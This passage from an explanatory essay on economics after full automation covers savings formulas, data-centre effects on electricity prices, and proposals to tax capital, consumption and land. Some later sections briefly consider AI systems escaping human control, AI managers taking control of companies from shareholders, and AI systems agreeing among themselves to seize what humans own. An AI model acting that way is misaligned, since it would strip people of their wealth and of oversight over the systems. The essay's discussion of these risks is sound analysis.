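As an illustration, take a household with no wages that spends c a year on necessities. These costs rise at a rate g, and the household's savings earn a return r. For savings of W to last forever, they have to grow as fast as the costs do. They earn rW, the household spends c, and gW must be left over, so rW − c = gW. Rearranging gives

W = c ÷ (r − g)

With costs of $10,000 in the first year, the household would need the following savings.

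| Return on savings | Costs rise 5% a year | 10% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $67,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 15% | $100,000 | $200,000 | No sum is enough |

People living off capital can afford rapidly rising costs if their rate of return (r) is far enough above the growth rate of those costs (g). Laine's gift of $500,000 would forever cover expenses that start at $10,000 a year if r exceeded g by two percentage points. If g equals or exceeds r, no sum can cover rising expenses forever.

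There is a reason to think this can't last for land. Investors value a plot using the same formula, with rent in place of costs. If a plot pays $10,000 a year and the rent is expected to rise by 15% a year, it is worth $200,000 to someone who could earn 20% elsewhere. As the expected growth of rent approaches 20%, the plot's value rises without limit, and investors would want to sell everything else to buy land at any price. Rents can outgrow the market return for some years, but investors can't consistently expect them to do so forever.

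This limits rents only in relation to the *market* return. If small owners earn less than large ones, rents could permanently grow faster than their savings. Suppose the market earns 20%, small owners earn 15% and rents rise by 16% a year. Land would still have a finite price, but no amount of savings earning 15% could pay the rent forever. Small owners could avoid this by buying the land they live on, if they could afford it, since its rent would then rise along with their costs.

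Households that start with too little may not notice for years. Suppose a household has $100,000, earns 20% a year and faces costs that rise by 15% a year, and would need $200,000 to cover those costs indefinitely. Its savings grow to about $190,000 over the first ten years, but then its costs exceed its returns, and the money runs out in year 17.

A single jump in prices can do as much damage. A household with $67,000 is secure if it earns 20% and its costs rise by 5% a year. If those costs doubled to $20,000 and then rose by 5% a year again, its savings would run out in the sixth year. Land prices are especially likely to jump, because buyers pay in advance for the rents they expect. People who plan to buy a home later could be unable to afford one before rents had risen much.

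### Electricity bills so far

People and machines compete more directly for energy than for most other things. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that AI systems might eventually price people out of it. He leaves the question open because AI systems might find it easier to expand in search of new resources. He thinks people would probably live much better than now during the transition, which he expects to last decades or even centuries.

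Data centres already buy power from the same grids as households. American studies published in 2026 mostly find small effects on household bills but disagree about the direction. Watten (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimates that data centres slightly lowered average retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Much of the cost of a power grid is fixed, so a large new customer spreads it over more units of electricity. Watten warns that supply constraints could reverse this effect. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), a brief on this research from an institute funded largely by electricity companies, reports no evidence that costs shifted onto households.

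Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania looked at more recent years and found a small increase. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities they studied (Nordqvist, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026). A home using 10 megawatt-hours a year, roughly typical in the United States, would pay an extra $17. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a larger estimate, or nearly $40 a year for the same home at July 2026 prices.

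Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) describes the evidence for large local increases in household bills as "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". One reason is that state regulators usually set household rates across a utility's whole territory, so people near a data centre share any extra costs with the utility's other customers.

The strain is clearer in wholesale markets, especially in PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions to decide how much to pay power plants for being available when needed. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a survey by the energy consultancy E3, attributes about half of the price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centres. The auction payments make up only part of a household's bill.

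Nationally, retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that data centres may have begun to outgrow some regional grids that year. Poorer rural households may have borne a disproportionate share of the higher costs, according to a study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). These households are also the least able to cover higher bills from savings.

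These studies are little help in predicting prices after full automation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, which would still leave most of it for everyone else. In a world full of robot factories, machines might use nearly all of it. In the years the studies cover, companies could respond to higher demand by building more power plants and lines, which is why a new data centre could sometimes lower other people's bills. The studies cannot show what households would pay once good sites for power plants and solar panels had run out.

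## Would ownership itself last, and could redistribution replace it?

Savings protect their owners only while governments and courts respect that ownership. Laine doubts that governments that no longer needed ordinary people's work would have much reason to keep them prosperous.

### Why states look after people

Laine gives several reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. The Enlightenment changed moral views, and growth made welfare affordable. To be strong, states also needed skilled workers, free scientists and a middle class with money to spend. AI would make welfare even more affordable, but it would end the state's need for people's skills. A state competing with others would gain more by spending on AI systems than on schools. People would also lose bargaining power, since strikes and mutinies matter only when the economy and the army depend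 on humans.

Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, so votes can evidently give people some of the protection that labour does. Laine also thinks democracy is the best safeguard. But only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies, and he fears that states that spend little on their citizens would slowly outcompete those that spend more. He wants people to secure lasting guarantees while they still have leverage.

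Laine doesn't expect governments to equalise wealth later. He cites Scheidel's finding that catastrophes caused nearly all past reductions in inequality, and he argues that countries and companies racing to build AI would need to please whoever could finance it. He allows for one exception, a new mass movement, perhaps of people who have time for politics because they have no jobs. Scheidel's evidence is more useful for predicting inequality than for predicting whether people would be materially secure. If AI made the economy many times larger, a small tax could keep everyone comfortable without changing how people ranked by wealth.

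In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future with countries that live on oil. A government funded by oil gains little from educating people it doesn't need to tax, and many such governments have neglected their citizens. But the results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers' policies depend on how they judge the threats to their own power.

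Norway did better than either. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. So the comparison shows that a state can neglect people it doesn't need, but not whether it will.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state with advanced AI might not need those people or have that reason to diversify. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and want countries to strengthen their democratic institutions in the meantime. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless, because higher wages would make it more profitable to build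 machines that replace workers. Delaying that replacement could still be useful if countries used the time to prepare.

### Losing ground without losing any rights

Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that human owners would lose most of their share of wealth even if the law protected them. He pointed to landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Within one or two centuries they were minor players, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

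The aristocrats owned farmland, while the new wealth came from factories and railways. Industrialists who began with a small loan could reinvest their profits until they overtook the landowners. After AGI, the most valuable capital could again be something that hardly exists today. Owners could in principle protect themselves by buying a share of everything, but index funds don't hold every start-up, and a young firm that grows fast on its own profits has little need to sell shares. Trammell was more hopeful in June 2026. He pointed out that most American companies of any size, measured by value, are still publicly traded, and he guessed that indexing would keep getting easier.

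Millidge also expects AI systems that act on their own behalf to keep some of the gains from using human-owned capital. To prevent this, owners would have to charge each system exactly what their capital was worth to it. Feudal landlords came close to doing this, because they knew what a field would yield and their tenants had few alternatives. But they couldn't tell how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the difference. AI managers would also know far more about a company than its human shareholders, who could therefore lose control of it long before they lost legal ownership.

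The human share of wealth depends heavily on how much of the return on human capital AI systems keep. Suppose that humans start with all the capital and that everyone reinvests all returns. Each time total capital doubles, AI systems keep a fraction f of the return on human capital, along with the whole return on their own. Human wealth then grows by a factor of 2 − f while total wealth doubles, so each doubling multiplies the human share by 1 − f/2.

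| Fraction AI systems keep (f) | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 974 times the start |
| 10% | 13.5 | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 2.4 | 6% | 58 times |

If capital doubled every year, humans would own more than half of it for over a century with a 1% leak, but for less than three years with a 50% leak. Even in the worst case shown, people would grow much richer in absolute terms. Millidge thinks human political power could outlast human economic power, so people might also keep some control for a while.

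He guesses that existing owners captured less than half of the value that new industries created in the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is true today. But the newcomers who took the rest were people. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, whatever they earn belongs to their human owners, so any value that existing owners fail to capture goes to other people. Small holders might still suffer, but humanity's total share of wealth would not shrink.

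Zvi Mowshowitz thinks there would be trouble whether or not AI systems can own property. Without property rights they would find it hard to trade, but if they had them they would be the best investors and end up owning nearly everything. Some writers, including Guive Assadi, favour granting these rights so that AI systems have a stake in the legal system. Millidge wants to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He sees little direct commercial reason for anyone to create them.

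Taxes could offset a leak. If governments taxed a fraction t of the return on AI-owned capital at each doubling and gave the money to humans, the human share in the illustration would settle at t ÷ (f + t), where f is the leak. With a 50% leak, a 10% tax would hold the human share at about 17%, provided AI systems kept paying the tax.

### Who would enforce property law?

Millidge's argument assumes that the law survives. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel give no reason to expect this, or to expect people to stay in charge of the institutions that protect property. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to claiming the sea by showing it a handwritten card.

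Jan Kulveit, who studies how people might gradually lose power to AI, explains in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is usually an entry in a database that a state or a company runs. It has force because the state can detect violations, can use violence and is willing to act. Economists normally take all this as given, and Kulveit cites Trammell's work as an example. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems might respect one another's property and still agree to seize what humans own. Wealthy groups without political power have often had their property seized.

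If AI systems escaped human control, people could lose everything, whatever they had invested in. Ownership is more likely to last if AI systems keep obeying people, since states could then enforce property law much as they do now. But whoever commanded those systems could also choose to stop enforcing it.

Trammell and Patel answer a narrower worry, that democracy would collapse once workers lost their economic importance. Some economists think democracy spread because industrial workers were valuable and could easily organise. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the capacity to destroy, which AI might spread widely, for example by helping more people engineer viruses. They don't want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they hope that, with some imagination, societies could give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym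 once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit answered that a virus kills people, so it does little to threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if such threats did work, governments would see large, free populations as a danger and would have a reason to shrink or confine them. Human rulers would still fear a virus, so his first point applies mainly to states run by AI systems. His second applies to any government, and it gets stronger as the threat becomes more credible. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress. If Eibl and Hertog are right that rulers' fear for their own survival shapes how they treat their people, such an army would also remove a reason to share wealth.

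### Taxing capital

While democracy lasts, people who own little could vote to redistribute. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They think it would be easier to justify than high taxes are now, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise, and because people tend to see income from inherited wealth as less fair than wages.

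The tax would slow growth more under full automation than it does today. Trammell and Patel argue that long-run growth now comes from labour-saving inventions, so lower saving doesn't permanently slow it. Under full automation, growth would come from reinvestment. If capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest 90% of their income, it grows about 27-fold in 20 years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and the recipients spend all of that money, capital grows less than 13-fold. The recipients could reduce this loss by reinvesting some of the money.

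Capital could also leave a country that raises taxes on it, because owners can build their next factory elsewhere without moving the existing one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. With a 5% annual return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, and with a 100% return this would take less than a year. Robot factories could operate in places without skilled workers, and perhaps at sea or in space.

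Governments can pressure tax havens now because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. A country that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon be larger than all the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI would help governments monitor one another and keep their promises. Mowshowitz thinks the major powers could tax capital anywhere on Earth if they wanted to, but he doubts that voters would still decide what those powers wanted.

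California held a small test of support for redistribution in November 2026, when it voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on residents worth more than $1 billion. CBS News projected that voters had rejected it. Backus (2026), in *California Prop 40 results*, reports that the union behind the measure may try again in 2028, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to a group leading the opposition. His donation shows how much a rich opponent can spend on a campaign. *CA Decides*, a guide from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute, notes that nine European countries have repealed wealth taxes, partly because they cost so much to administer. The vote is weak evidence of how people without wages would vote, because most Californian voters don't depend on redistribution to live, and billionaires can move to another state.

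Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as wages matter. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes a fifth of their returns, machines have to earn 6.25% before tax. Investors stop building machines that earn less, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. Those who still invest get their 5%. If machines can easily replace workers, the tax shrinks the capital stock even more. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still respond by saving less.

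Albrecht's argument is a good reason for caution during the transition. He thinks the problem would persist after labour's share had fallen to zero, but by then people would have no wages to lose. They would gain from payments funded by the tax, even if the tax slowed economic growth.

### Taxing spending, inheritances and land

On 3 January 2026 Trammell and Patel added a note about a tax that would not slow growth. In an economy where output rises in proportion to capital, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, discourages neither spending nor saving. Suppose the government takes 20% of all spending. A person with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at a 20% return and buy $96 worth next year. Waiting still gets them 20% more, as it would without the tax.

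*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours a consumption tax, and in its model higher rates reduce inequality in after-tax income. But people who reinvest everything never pay the tax, and Trammell and Patel accept that wealth would still become completely concentrated in the end. Limiting the power that comes with wealth would therefore also require a tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that governments would have to tax capital directly if AI used large amounts of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Mowshowitz warns that taxing people but not AI systems would speed up the loss of human power.

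Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. People usually care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore be less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on the living. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich might stop dying, which would leave few inheritances to tax.

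Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody would want to own a plot that cost more in tax than it brought in. Because natural resources account for no more than about 5% of world income, Trammell and Patel conclude that such taxes couldn't contain inequality. The taxes could still do a lot for material security. If the economy grew to a hundred times its present size, 5% of it would be five times today's entire income, though how well people could live on that would depend on the price of necessities.

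A minimum spending rule for individuals, like the one for American foundations, would stop the fortunes of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's. In effect it would be a 100% tax on saving above some limit. Mowshowitz expects it to cause enormous waste and asks what would count as spending. Trammell and Patel expect some people to try to pass off investments such as research as spending. They also suggest that poor people might need a *maximum* spending rate, since anyone who used up their capital could leave their descendants with nothing to live on.

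Governments could also help small savers earn what large investors earn. Trammell and Patel propose letting some banks invest deposits more freely, backed by stronger deposit insurance, and making it easier for fast-growing firms to list on the stock market. These measures would narrow the gap in returns but would not help people who have no savings.

### Payments or shares?

In the June 2026 conversation that Patel hosted, Trammell treated what to tax and what to give people as separate questions. Imas favoured a mixture of measures. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could provide a minimum income as soon as it became law. But Imas worried that people living on government payments would depend on whoever was in power, and could no longer fall back on work if a new government stopped paying.

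He saw universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares, as a way to reduce this dependence. The shares would take time to pay off, and someone would have to choose them. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an obscure robotics company took over its business. Trammell suggested that governments should buy shares for everyone with money from a broad tax, instead of seizing a company that happens to be famous. Patel proposed funding this with a consumption tax. He also feared that even a small wealth tax would keep rising, as income taxes did, and would discourage investment.

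Shares would spread ownership, which matters to Trammell and Patel because they think private ownership is worth keeping mainly to disperse power. If only income mattered, they write, the state could own all the capital and pay everyone equally, and AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another. But shares would protect people only partly. A government could change the law on shares, just as it could cancel a payment, and small shareholders already have little say in the companies they own.

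Poor countries have an even harder problem, because their citizens can't vote for redistribution in the countries where AI companies pay tax. Trammell advised them to start investing in the world economy now, either through state investment funds or by subsidising their citizens' purchases of shares. If returns became very high, even small investments would grow large. He would put this ahead of retraining workers, but would do both in case AGI arrives slowly.

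Imas thought the outcome would depend on whether AI turned out more like electricity or social media. Most of the gains from electricity went to the people and companies that used it, while social media platforms kept much of the value they created. If freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, companies everywhere could use AGI, and Nigeria could benefit by buying an ordinary index fund. If a few firms keep the gains, a fund would have to own those particular firms. In either case, much of a poor country's wealth would consist of claims on foreign companies, and the country would have little power to stop a foreign government from freezing or taxing them.
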